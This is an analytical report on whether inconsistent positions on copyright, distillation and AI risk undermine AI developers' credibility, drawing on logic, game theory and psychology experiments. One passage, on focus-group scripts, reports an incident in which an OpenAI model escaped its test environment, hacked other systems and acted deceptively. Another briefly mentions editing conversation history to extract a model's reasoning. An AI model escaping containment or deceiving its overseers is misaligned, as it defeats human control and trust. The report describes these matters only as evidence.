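# How inconsistent positions on data, openness and risk affect the credibility of AI developers

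## What counts as inconsistency, and why it can make a speaker less believable

AI developers are the companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Much of what outsiders know about these models comes from the companies, which also lobby, testify and go to court over the rules that will bind them. It therefore matters whether people should believe what they say. Critics often doubt the companies because their positions seem inconsistent.

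OpenAI has both defended and objected to companies training AI models on other people's material without permission. In March 2025, in a submission to the White House's science office, OpenAI (2025) asked the US government to preserve American models' "ability to learn from copyrighted material". In February 2026, it complained to a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American developers, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

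A few terms recur in these disputes. Scraping is the automated copying of web pages or other online material, here to train models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls the method legitimate, since developers routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, but objects to rivals using it to extract what they did not build. Fair use is the US legal doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission. Whether it covers AI training is unsettled. In *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, Hendrix (2026) reported in November that a federal judge in Manhattan would soon take up the question. Open weights are a model's trained parameters, released so that anyone can download and run the model.

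In this report, credibility means how much a statement changes a listener's beliefs because of who said it, given how knowledgeable and honest the listener thinks the speaker is. It is narrower than popularity or general trust. People may dislike a company and still learn a good deal when it admits a fault. A speaker loses credibility when something they say or do weakens their ability to change listeners' beliefs.

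### Four kinds of inconsistency

A speaker is inconsistent when two of their statements conflict, or when their conduct conflicts with a statement. The philosopher Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, distinguishes contradictions among a speaker's commitments from contradictions between a speaker's proposals and actions. For companies, it helps to divide contradictions among statements further, by when the company spoke and to whom.

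A speaker may hold two conflicting positions at once. OpenAI's 2025 submission may be an example. In it, the company asks for freedom to train on copyrighted works but also complains that the Chinese Communist Party treats violations of American intellectual property rights as "a feature, not a flaw". The two passages are compatible if training on copyrighted works is lawful. OpenAI made both statements on the same day, so it cannot reconcile them by appealing to new information, and its consistency depends on whether it has a principle that separates the two cases.

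A reversal is an inconsistency in which a later position replaces an earlier one, as when a company promises open weights and then keeps its models closed. Reversals are often innocent. Aikin imagines someone telling an atheist that he can't be sincere because he was once an altar boy. If that was thirty years ago, the two positions hardly conflict, and they conflict even less if he was a child doing what his family expected. A company that never changed its mind in a fast-moving field would be a poor guide to that field.

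People usually call a conflict between word and deed hypocrisy. Aikin's standard example is a father who smokes but tells his son not to. The charge against companies that warn of catastrophic AI while building it has the same form. Aikin adds that a hypocrite in the full sense also pretends to be a model of the conduct they recommend, so a father who says "don't end up like me" is not a hypocrite in that sense.

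The remaining kind is a conflict between what a speaker tells different audiences. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses when this should worry a listener. Suppose a firm wants its bond-raters to think it is prosperous and its union to think it is not. Neither audience can rely on what the firm says in private. If the firm has to make one statement to both, its incentives to overstate and understate its prosperity may cancel out, making the statement believable. But a wider audience can also make a speaker less honest, as when someone writes a letter of recommendation that the candidate is going to read. AI developers describe their models to investors, customers, courts and regulators, often separately. Comparing these accounts afterwards puts some of the same pressure on developers as a single public statement would.

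### Five questions to ask of each case

Some apparent inconsistencies disappear on inspection. Five questions help to sort them.

1. Is the subject the same? In another of Aikin's examples, a child sent to bed at 7:30 protests that her father stays up later. There is no double standard, because adults need less sleep. The protest is still reasonable, since the child does not know this and her father now has to explain it.

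2. Is the speaker the same? Companies speak through chief executives, lawyers, lobbyists and researchers, who do not always agree. Charges against "the industry" may also join one firm's words to another firm's conduct. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood listed Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation. That shows a common complaint, but each company's consistency depends on what that company has said and done about copying.

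3. Have circumstances changed? New evidence, a new law or a new kind of model can justify a new position. The explanation is stronger if the company gave it at the time, and if the change came before the reversal.

4. Does a stated principle separate the two positions? Anthropic, for example, bases its complaint about distillation partly on fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, which would distinguish it from a complaint about learning as such. A principle deserves more weight if the company stated it before needing it, and most weight if the company also follows it where it loses money by doing so.

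5. Does every shift favour the speaker's interest? A single convenient change of mind proves little. If a company has changed position six times, and each time in the direction that saved it money, a listener can predict the next change without knowing any of the reasons given.

The answers about subject, speaker, circumstances and principle determine whether an inconsistency is real. The answer about interest affects how much it should reduce the speaker's credibility. How often the inconsistency occurs also matters. Aikin argues that a vegetarian who once gave in at a famous barbecue restaurant is weak-willed, but her belief may be sincere. If she regularly stops there for lunch, her friends may conclude that she does not hold the belief at all.

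### Why "you do it too" does not refute a claim

Logic textbooks call this reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", and class it as a fallacy. Somebody recommends a course of action but fails to follow it, and an opponent concludes that the recommendation is wrong. That conclusion does not follow, since a father who smokes can still be right that cigarettes would harm his son's lungs. Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, sums up the traditional view that the reply is a legitimate request for the speaker to make his positions consistent, but not a good argument.

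Aikin thinks this leaves something out. The son in the example never claimed that smoking was safe, only that his father had no right to lecture him. In Aikin's reconstruction of the reasoning, the father smokes while advising against it, and his conduct is better evidence of his beliefs than his words are, so he does not sincerely hold the view he is urging. Nobody should defer to an authority who does not believe his own advice, so the son should give his father's word no special weight on this subject. He may still find out from a doctor that the advice was right.

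The argument is weakest where it infers insincerity from conduct. The father may believe everything he said and smoke because he is addicted, in which case his smoking is evidence for part of what he said. Aikin calls this reply "tu quoque judo". He also describes cases in which the speaker could not sensibly act alone. A train passenger who says that everyone should rush an armed robber is not a hypocrite for staying in his seat, because if he rushed alone he would just be shot. AI developers who say they would slow down if their rivals did are relying on the same kind of defence, which works only if slowing down alone would achieve nothing or make things worse.

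A more serious objection is that speakers usually give arguments, and how good an argument is does not depend on who makes it. If the father cites the medical evidence, his habits seem irrelevant. Aikin answers that the listener may be unable to judge the argument. Someone outside a field cannot easily tell whether the evidence is cherry-picked or whether the speaker has skipped the standard objections. For that listener, signs that the speaker is insincere or incompetent are "meta evidence", which gives a reason to suspect the argument without showing what is wrong with it.

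A charge of inconsistency should therefore damage a speaker's credibility most when listeners are least able to check the speaker's claims. Legal arguments are relatively easy to check. In September 2026 the US Department of Justice filed a brief supporting OpenAI's claim of fair use, and on Techdirt's *fair use* page the writer Mike Masnick called the brief correct while saying that the department had no credibility. Masnick had followed copyright law for decades and did not need to take the department's word. An AI developer's report on how an unreleased model behaved in the company's own tests is much harder to check. Few outsiders can repeat the tests, so most have to rely on the company's honesty and competence.

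### How listeners weigh a speaker's motives

Psychologists have tested whether listeners discount speakers they suspect of bias. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes one of the best-known experiments, published by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken in 1978. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change slowly and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech for the environmental side. Some participants learned that he had earlier ties to industry, others that he had ties to environmental groups. His audience also varied between company workers and a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who lived off tourism.

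The experimenters distinguished between knowledge bias, where listeners suspect that a speaker's background has distorted his view, and reporting bias, where they suspect that he is shading what he says to suit his audience. When the candidate's environmental past fitted his speech, participants judged him sincere but less likely to be right. They also judged him insincere if he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear. Each suspicion made him less persuasive than a candidate who had gone against expectations.

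The same distinction applies to AI developers. An engineer who has spent ten years on a technology may honestly overrate its power to help or harm, and proof that the engineer is sincere would not remove that worry. The experiment also suggests that inconsistency does not always reduce credibility. One of the most persuasive candidates was the lawyer with an industrial past who spoke in favor of protecting the river. His speech conflicted with his record, which helped him because he was speaking against his apparent loyalties. Experiments on hypocrisy test a different situation, in which a speaker ignores the advice he gives to others.

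Wood lists several studies in which speakers who defied expectation seemed more honest and persuaded more people, but she notes that other studies did not find the predicted result. In one of these (Koeske and Crano, 1968), a speaker who said the expected thing lost a little credibility in the ratings but was just as persuasive as a speaker about whom listeners knew nothing. A drop in a speaker's credibility ratings is therefore weak evidence that the speaker has become less persuasive.

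### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists reach a similar conclusion by assuming that speakers say whatever benefits them. They call a statement cheap talk if it is free to make, binds nobody and cannot be verified. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the example of a job applicant, Sally, to explain why it can still be informative. Suppose Sally would be bored in an easy job if her ability is high, and miserable in a hard job if it is low. She then has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can simply ask her. Now suppose the hard job pays better and nobody can monitor her work, so she wants it either way. She will claim high ability even if hers is low, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

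Most real cases lie in between, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models them. An informed sender makes a statement, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Their interests overlap but are not identical. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in part of the proof, and the theorem stands.) Under further assumptions, statements become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

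An example with invented numbers shows why the ranges appear. A company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator considers every level equally likely, and the company wants the regulator to believe a level 0.1 below the true one. Exact reports cannot work, because a company at 0.9 would report 0.8, the regulator would learn to add 0.1, and the company would then report an even lower number. But suppose the company can say only "low", which the regulator takes to mean 0 to 0.7, or "high", meaning 0.7 to 1. The regulator acts on the midpoints, 0.35 and 0.85. A company at 0.9 wants the regulator to believe 0.8, which is much closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it truthfully says "high". A company at exactly 0.7 wants the regulator to believe 0.6, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it is indifferent and the boundary falls there. The boundary rises as the gap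 between the true level and the one the company wants believed widens. Once that gap reaches 0.25, the boundary is at 1, so every company says "low" and the regulator learns nothing.

When words alone don't convince, a speaker can use a costly signal, a statement or act that is believable because an insincere person would find it too burdensome. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s. His best-known example is education, which can reveal ability if less able people would find it too burdensome to obtain. An AI developer could send such a signal by delaying a profitable product on safety grounds, provided that the delay really is expensive. A statement against interest works in a related way. If a company admits that its own product failed a test, listeners have trouble finding a selfish motive for the admission.

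People in these models are more calculating than real people. Farrell and Rabin note that people lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests. Farrell and Gibbons also leave reputation out of their analysis. Reputation is the main issue for AI developers, because listeners use a company's record to guess what sort of speaker it is.

### A worked example

Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to put a size on a credibility cost. All the numbers here are invented. A listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger from AI is real. A company then warns of it. The listener believes that the company would give this warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not. The revised belief is

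(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42, or about 43%.

Now suppose the listener decides that the company gains from such warnings, perhaps because they advertise how powerful its models are, and that it would issue them with probability 0.75 even without any danger. The same warning then raises the listener's belief only to about 23%. The warning raised belief by 23 percentage points in the first case and by 3 in the second, so the loss of credibility is 20 points.

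An inconsistency usually just makes the listener unsure which sort of company is speaking. If the two possibilities seem equally likely, the chance of a false warning is the average of 0.3 and 0.75, and the listener's belief in the danger rises to 30%. The numbers are different for an admission against interest. The company might well keep quiet about a real danger, so the listener puts the chance of an admission at 0.5 if the danger is real, but at only 0.05 if there is nothing to admit.

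| What the listener thinks of the statement | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Belief afterwards (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission against interest | 0.5 | 0.05 | 71% |
| Warning from a fairly careful company | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |
| Warning from a company that may be either sort | 0.9 | 0.525 | 30% |
| Warning from a company that gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.75 | 23% |
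| Warning the company would give regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |

How far a statement moves the listener depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. The admission is less likely than the warning whether or not the danger is real, but it moves the listener furthest because it is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The ratio also depends on the speaker's motives, which people disagree about. A listener who thinks talk of danger frightens customers away will treat a warning almost like an admission, while one who thinks it attracts investors will put the warning near the bottom of the table.

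In the bottom row, the warning is not evidence for or against danger, so the listener's belief stays at 20%, where she started. It would fall below 20% only if she thought the company was more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was, and a motive to exaggerate does not by itself imply that. Someone who moves from "they would say that anyway" to "so there is nothing to worry about" has made the textbook *tu quoque* mistake. Without the company's warning, the danger is still as likely as the rest of the evidence makes it.

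## Experiments on people who do not follow their own advice

Bayes's rule shows how a speaker might lose credibility, but the size of the loss has to be measured. No experiment has measured it for AI developers. The closest evidence is about climate change, where scientists and politicians are often accused of flying too much or living in large houses.

### A climate researcher with a high energy bill

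In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher. He tells his audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport, then recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. In the question period, someone asks how much energy he uses at home. In half the versions, he has a modest house, a low bill and efficient appliances. In the others, he has a large house and a high bill, and has not yet switched to green electricity. Each participant read one of the 12 versions, chosen at random.

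Participants then rated six statements about the researcher, such as that his advocacy was sincere and that he gave good advice. Attari and colleagues combined the answers into a credibility score from -1 to +1. The frugal researcher averaged +0.51 and the wasteful one +0.07. In a smaller study they published in 2016, the scores were +0.55 and 0.00. Participants were therefore close to neutral, on average, about the wasteful researcher. Advocating nuclear power or a stable population, the two least popular policies, lowered his score by only about 0.07 points.

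Part of the gap between the two researchers' ratings comes from the scale itself. One of its six statements was that the researcher's behaviour matched his advice, and participants had just read whether it did. But even if every participant had given one researcher the highest rating on that statement and the other the lowest, this would explain only 0.33 of the 0.44 points, so participants must also have rated the inconsistent researcher lower on other statements.

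The researcher's energy use affected support for his policies much less than it affected his credibility. Participants rated their support from 1 to 5, and for five of the six policies it was about 0.2 points lower when he was wasteful. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero. As a share of the whole scale, his credibility score fell by 22% and support for most of his policies by about 5%. The fall in support is the better guide to how much persuasive power he lost.

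Attari and colleagues nevertheless think credibility is probably the main influence on policy support, because the two are strongly correlated. Among participants who rated the carbon-tax advocate below -0.5, 26 of 34 opposed the tax. Among those who rated him above +0.75, 69 of 81 supported it. But participants gave their views on the policy before rating the researcher, and opposition to the tax may well have lowered their opinion of him. If the whole correlation were due to credibility's effect on support, the loss of 0.44 credibility points should have cut support for nuclear power by about 0.4 points, roughly twice the observed drop.

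The experiment also had no neutral version in which nobody asks about the researcher's house, so some of the gap may be a reward for the frugal researcher rather than a penalty for the wasteful one.

### Whether a speaker can repair the damage

In a separate survey of 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues tested what happens when the researcher changes his behavior. Some participants learned that he flew constantly or wasted energy at home. Others learned that he used to do so but had partly or completely reformed. In the home-energy version, the partial reformer had made modest changes, fitting efficient light bulbs and adjusting his thermostat, while the complete reformer had moved to a smaller house and put solar panels on the roof. The unreformed researcher scored about as badly as the wasteful researchers in the 2016 study, while both partial and complete reformers scored about as well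 as the frugal ones.

This is encouraging for speakers who have changed their behavior, but it does not quite test whether trust can be regained. Participants heard about the old habit and the new one together, so nobody had time to feel misled and then regain trust. The reforms also brought the researcher's conduct into line with his advice. When a company drops a promise, its conduct moves away from what it said, and there is no reason to expect listeners to forgive that as readily.

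### What people dislike about hypocrites

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, propose that people think less of hypocrites because of what they call false signalling. Someone who condemns a practice implies that they don't engage in it, and gains a reputation for good behaviour. A hypocrite gains that reputation by deception. Other possible reasons for thinking less of hypocrites are that they are inconsistent, lack self-control, or knowingly do wrong.

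The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies that tested the theory. In Study 1, 619 people read four stories about wrongdoing, including one about an athlete taking banned drugs and one about a student cheating in a take-home exam. In each story, either the character whom participants had to judge or somebody else condemned the wrongdoing. Condemning it made the character look better, but only when participants knew nothing about how the character behaved. In Study 2, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than claiming to behave well.

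In Study 3, participants thought worse of a hypocrite who illegally downloaded music while condemning the practice than of a liar who did it and falsely denied it. This fits the theory, since condemnation had turned out to be a more convincing signal than denial.

Study 4 separated false signalling from inconsistency by introducing "honest hypocrites", who condemn a practice but admit that they sometimes engage in it. Their words and deeds conflict as much as other hypocrites' do, yet participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. In Study 5, hypocrites confessed to a different wrong of equal seriousness, and participants did not forgive them. An admission seems to help because it corrects the false impression, not because people admire confession in general.

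The climate researcher also admits his high energy bill, but he still loses credibility. The different result may reflect a different comparison. Jordan and colleagues compared honest hypocrites with silent wrongdoers, while Attari and colleagues compared the wasteful researcher with a frugal one. Admitting a fault may remove the extra penalty for hypocrisy and still leave the speaker worse off than someone without the fault. The researcher also admitted his bill only when asked. And participants were judging him as a source of advice, so his habits gave them a reason to doubt that he believed his own advice.

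If the theory carries over to AI developers, an open contradiction should damage their credibility less than a hidden one. A company that warns about AI while openly building it does not mislead people about what it does, though it could still mislead them about how carefully it does it.

The University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) reports on the related question of why people have a norm against hypocrisy. Schaefer and Jeffers answer it with a model of moral communication, published in the journal *Utilitas*. Suppose a vegan organisation is hiring. The job is comfortable, so meat-eaters want it too, and anyone can claim to be a vegan. If there is no penalty for lying, the employer has no reason to believe the claim. But suppose liars who get caught face anger and disgrace. If the job is worth 1 to a meat-eater and the expected penalty for lying is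 more than 1, only real vegans will make the claim, and the employer can believe them. If the expected penalty is below 1, meat-eaters will go on lying. The expected penalty depends on the chance of detection, so if only one lie in ten comes to light, the penalty for those caught has to be more than ten times the value of the job.

People who have nothing against eating meat or veganism still object to a meat-eater who preaches veganism. On the model's account, their objection helps to keep people honest about their commitments. That would make the norm against hypocrisy useful, though it does not prove that the norm arose for this reason. Piovarchy gives a similar account of hypocritical blame and extends it to hypocritical statements that blame nobody. Many of AI developers' promises and warnings are of that kind.

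Schaefer also thinks the theory can help people judge accusations of hypocrisy. Some accusations protect honest communication, while others just attract attention or serve a political purpose. By that standard, a complaint against an AI developer is strongest when people relied on a false impression the company gave of its own conduct.

### Disapproval and behaviour

People can disapprove of a hypocrite without doing anything differently. In *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, Niella, Navajas and Deroy (2025) showed 706 Americans social media posts about politicians who harmed the environment, for example by using private jets. Participants rated this conduct less acceptable when the politician had also preached green principles (2.83 on average, against 3.49 when the politician had not).

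Participants then divided an imaginary $100 among an environmental charity, a group that denies climate change and a neutral charity. The researchers promised to donate real money according to one participant's choices. Reading about hypocrisy had no detectable effect on the donations.

Participants penalized hypocrisy less if they strongly supported climate policies or if the politician was on their own side. Niella and colleagues warn that accusations of hypocrisy may mainly strengthen the doubts of people who already oppose the cause. The evidence is mixed, because the 2016 climate study found large effects whether or not people cared about climate change.

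A speaker's conduct may matter more when the speaker asks listeners to do the same thing. Attari and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kraft-Todd and others, which found that people promoting solar panels were far better at persuading others to install them if they had installed panels themselves. AI developers rarely ask the public to copy them. They more often ask people to accept a factual claim or support a law, which is closer to the policy question in the climate experiment.

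### A company that misdescribes its use of AI

All these speakers are individuals, but *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) tested a company, a fictitious health insurer rather than an AI developer. 401 Americans were asked to imagine finding the insurer online, where it claimed either that it used AI in its services or that it did not. In the scenario, the customer falls ill a few months later, the insurer pays less than expected, and the customer learns whether it used AI to calculate the payment. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, and the table gives the averages.

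| What the insurer said | What it did | Attitude to the insurer | Likelihood of renewing | Sense of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It uses AI | Used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| It uses AI | Did not use AI | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| It does not use AI | Used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| It does not use AI | Did not use AI | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared each dishonest insurer with the honest one that had made the same claim. In this comparison, falsely denying the use of AI seems to greatly worsen consumers' attitudes towards the insurer, with a score of 2.12 against 3.39. Falsely boasting of AI seems to do no harm, at 2.44 against 2.49. The researchers suggest that consumers have come to expect companies to boast about AI, but feel betrayed when a company hides it.

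However, the two insurers that denied using AI differ in more than honesty, because the one that lied also used AI to decide what a sick customer would get. Comparing insurers that behaved in the same way gives a different result. Among those that used AI, falsely denying it lowered the attitude score by 0.37 points and the likelihood of renewing by 0.09. Among those that did not use AI, falsely claiming to use it lowered the attitude score by 0.95 points, so the false claim appears to be worse than the false denial.

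Participants may simply have disliked any health insurer they associated with AI, whether or not it lied. The only insurer that scored fairly well neither used AI nor claimed to. Every version of the story also ended with a disappointing payment, so scores were already low and had little room to fall. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people punish companies for inconsistency itself.

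### Who delivers a message about AI

A few studies have varied the source of a message about AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans. Some read good news about AI's effect on the environment, some read bad news, and a control group read nothing. The news came from either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from -100 to 100, good news raised participants' opinion of AI's environmental effect by about 21 points, and bad news lowered it by about 29. The messenger clearly affected only one of many outcomes, a preference for fridges with AI, and that could easily be chance. But the two sources were not very different, since the journalist was reporting scientists' findings and neither source was selling AI.

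*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which 111 AI experts each received one of several passages at random. The passages included AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary of AI safety worries, Bill Joy's older warning about other technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future. Because the passages differed in their arguments as well as their authors, the survey cannot isolate the effect of the author.

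Focus groups provide the most direct evidence on company heads. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how American men and women reacted to scripts in favour of AI safety rules. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

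These were not controlled experiments, so they don't establish that conservatives distrusted the three executives. The August script differed in other ways, and it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. The subject may also have been the problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test, on 1,063 people, of messages about AI risk that varied in theme but not in speaker. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children worked best.

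The July groups also supported six specific policies, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not a warning had made them fear a catastrophe. The climate experiment similarly found that a speaker's ratings could fall sharply while support for his policies fell only slightly.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) comes closest to measuring a loss of credibility directly. Its 2,144 American participants each held a misconception about economic policy and discussed it with ChatGPT over three rounds. A warning that the model was politically biased made it 28% less persuasive, a substantial loss that still left most of its persuasive effect intact. The study did not test accusations of inconsistency or the persuasiveness of the company that made the chatbot.

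No published experiment appears to test whether an AI developer's inconsistency makes its statements less persuasive. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. One group could read a company's warning and learn that the company had acted against it, a second could read the same warning alone, and a third could read no warning. Researchers could then compare how much each group's views changed, and ask again a month later.

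### From a fictional researcher to an AI developer

The climate results come from participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their median age was 34, and about 40% called themselves liberal and 14% conservative. They only roughly resemble the public, and they hardly resemble regulators, judges or investors at all. An official who deals with a company for years has other evidence about its honesty, and so may care less about one contradiction, but may also notice many more of them.

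Participants also learned a single undisputed fact about a stranger and answered straight away. Real companies dispute the facts, explain themselves and have defenders. Newspapers may repeat an accusation for years, or most people may never hear of it. Attari and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how long the effects last, or whether support in a survey leads to political action.

The choice of example probably makes the effect look larger than it would be for many real speakers. The experimenters used home energy partly because it had produced the biggest effects in 2016, and partly because participants might excuse a researcher for flying to do his job. A researcher who wastes energy at home has no such excuse, since green electricity would cost him only slightly more. AI developers, however, say that stopping alone would achieve nothing, or that they need to build advanced models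 to study them. A listener who accepts either excuse will see much less hypocrisy in their conduct.

People may also expect less of companies to begin with. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Amodei argued that the public's negative view of AI is mainly a "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the tech industry that goes back decades. Amodei was answering the charge that warnings by AI leaders had caused the problem, so he had a reason to prefer this explanation. But if he is right, many listeners already discount what AI developers say, and a new inconsistency can reduce the developers' credibility only a little further.

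Other evidence suggests that AI developers could suffer more than ordinary hypocrites. Dong and colleagues (2021) found that people feel more outrage at hypocrites who seem competent, even when that competence has nothing to do with the wrong they committed. They call this the "Calculating Hypocrites Effect". Most people probably regard the leading AI developers as highly competent. Under the false-signalling theory, a company also has more to lose if it has won customers, staff or political support by presenting itself as more responsible than its rivals.

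## Copying the web and objecting to being copied

AI developers train their models on other people's writing, mostly without asking, but object when another company trains a model on their models' output. There is an argument for each position, and whether developers are being inconsistent depends on whether the two arguments are compatible.

### What the developers say

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* is a running account of the case the newspaper brought in December 2023. In it, OpenAI says that it trains on "publicly available data" and that this is fair use. American judges weigh four factors in fair use cases: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI relies mostly on purpose and market effect. It says its models analyse text to do something new, which lawyers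 call a transformative use, and do not replace the originals.

The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief filed in the same case, makes this argument more fully. The department's lawyers distinguish between collecting text, training a language model on it and answering users. They defend only the training, and accept that each stage may raise separate copyright questions. They argue that training reveals nothing to the public, so it cannot replace anything people would have bought. Their example is Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. Nobody thinks she owed him money each time she published something of her own.

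Developers object to distillation in their contracts as well as publicly. According to Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*, most leading developers ban automated extraction and large-scale querying in their terms of service. The table compares OpenAI's account of its own training with Anthropic's account of what Chinese developers did to its model, Claude.

| | OpenAI on training with other people's work | Anthropic on rivals training with Claude's answers |
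|---|---|---|
| Material | Publicly available text | Answers to millions of prompts |
| Description | Fair use that benefits everyone | Illicit extraction of capabilities |
| Permission | Websites can tell OpenAI's crawlers what they prefer | Terms of service forbid it, and Anthropic does not sell access in China |
| Effect on the owner | No harm to the market for the originals | Rivals gain its capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost |

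The table shows one position from each company, but both hold both positions. OpenAI has also complained to Congress about DeepSeek, and Anthropic persuaded a judge in 2025 that training on books is fair use. Neither company can therefore say that critics are comparing its statements with another company's conduct.

### The complaints and the lawsuits

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled OpenAI's best. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of this.

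Anthropic was meanwhile defending its own copying. Authors had sued it for training on their books, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate websites and kept them in a permanent library, and Alsup ruled that fair use did not excuse that. In September the company settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). Anthropic was exposed to damages because it had acquired and kept pirated copies of books it could have bought and scanned, not because it had trained on them, so it is a mistake to cite the settlement as proof that AI training is theft.

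Reddit, the discussion website, also sued Anthropic in June 2025. Its main complaint was that Anthropic had broken Reddit's user agreement, which bans commercial use of the site's content without permission. It did not claim copyright infringement. Reddit alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputes the claims.

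The complaints about distillation became much more specific in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, the legal website Just Security reports. Anthropic then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

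Anthropic said the companies had bought access through resellers, who spread the requests over large networks of accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' traffic. It said it had traced the campaigns to the three companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details make the accusation more believable, but Anthropic published a summary and not the underlying records, so most readers have to trust its account.

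*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. That summer Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. In October Anthropic reported further attempts and announced new defences, which *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes. One of them stops users from editing the history of a conversation, a trick that can make a model reveal its reasoning.

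The developers held both positions throughout this period, so they cannot explain the conflict by saying that circumstances changed. They have to argue that the two kinds of copying are different, and they offer four distinctions.

### Broken contracts and false accounts

One defence of developers who copy the web but object to being copied is that Chinese developers lied to gain access to their models. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, similarly distinguishes an attack from legitimate use by its intent to extract capabilities in violation of the provider's terms. On this view, anyone may learn from what is freely available but may not use a false identity to obtain what the owner has refused to sell them.

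This principle is reasonable and fits the law fairly well. Someone who distils a model studies its answers and never touches its code or weights. Monash Lens compares this to reverse engineering, which copyright law tolerates, and concludes that developers have a better chance with contract law.

Developers could also argue that getting permission for web text is impractical. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag argues that licensing cannot supply the trillions of words that a leading model needs, because there are too many owners to deal with. A company that wants to train on Claude's answers would have to ask only Anthropic. Asking would not have helped the Chinese developers, though, since Anthropic refuses to sell to them.

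Developers' own records weaken their objections to being copied. Anthropic took books from pirate sites when it could have bought them. If Reddit's allegations are true, Anthropic also ignored Reddit's terms of service and kept accessing the site after saying it had stopped. The comparison is not exact, because anyone with a browser can read most of Reddit, and a bot can do so without a false identity. Still, much of Anthropic's complaint, like Reddit's, is about a broken agreement.

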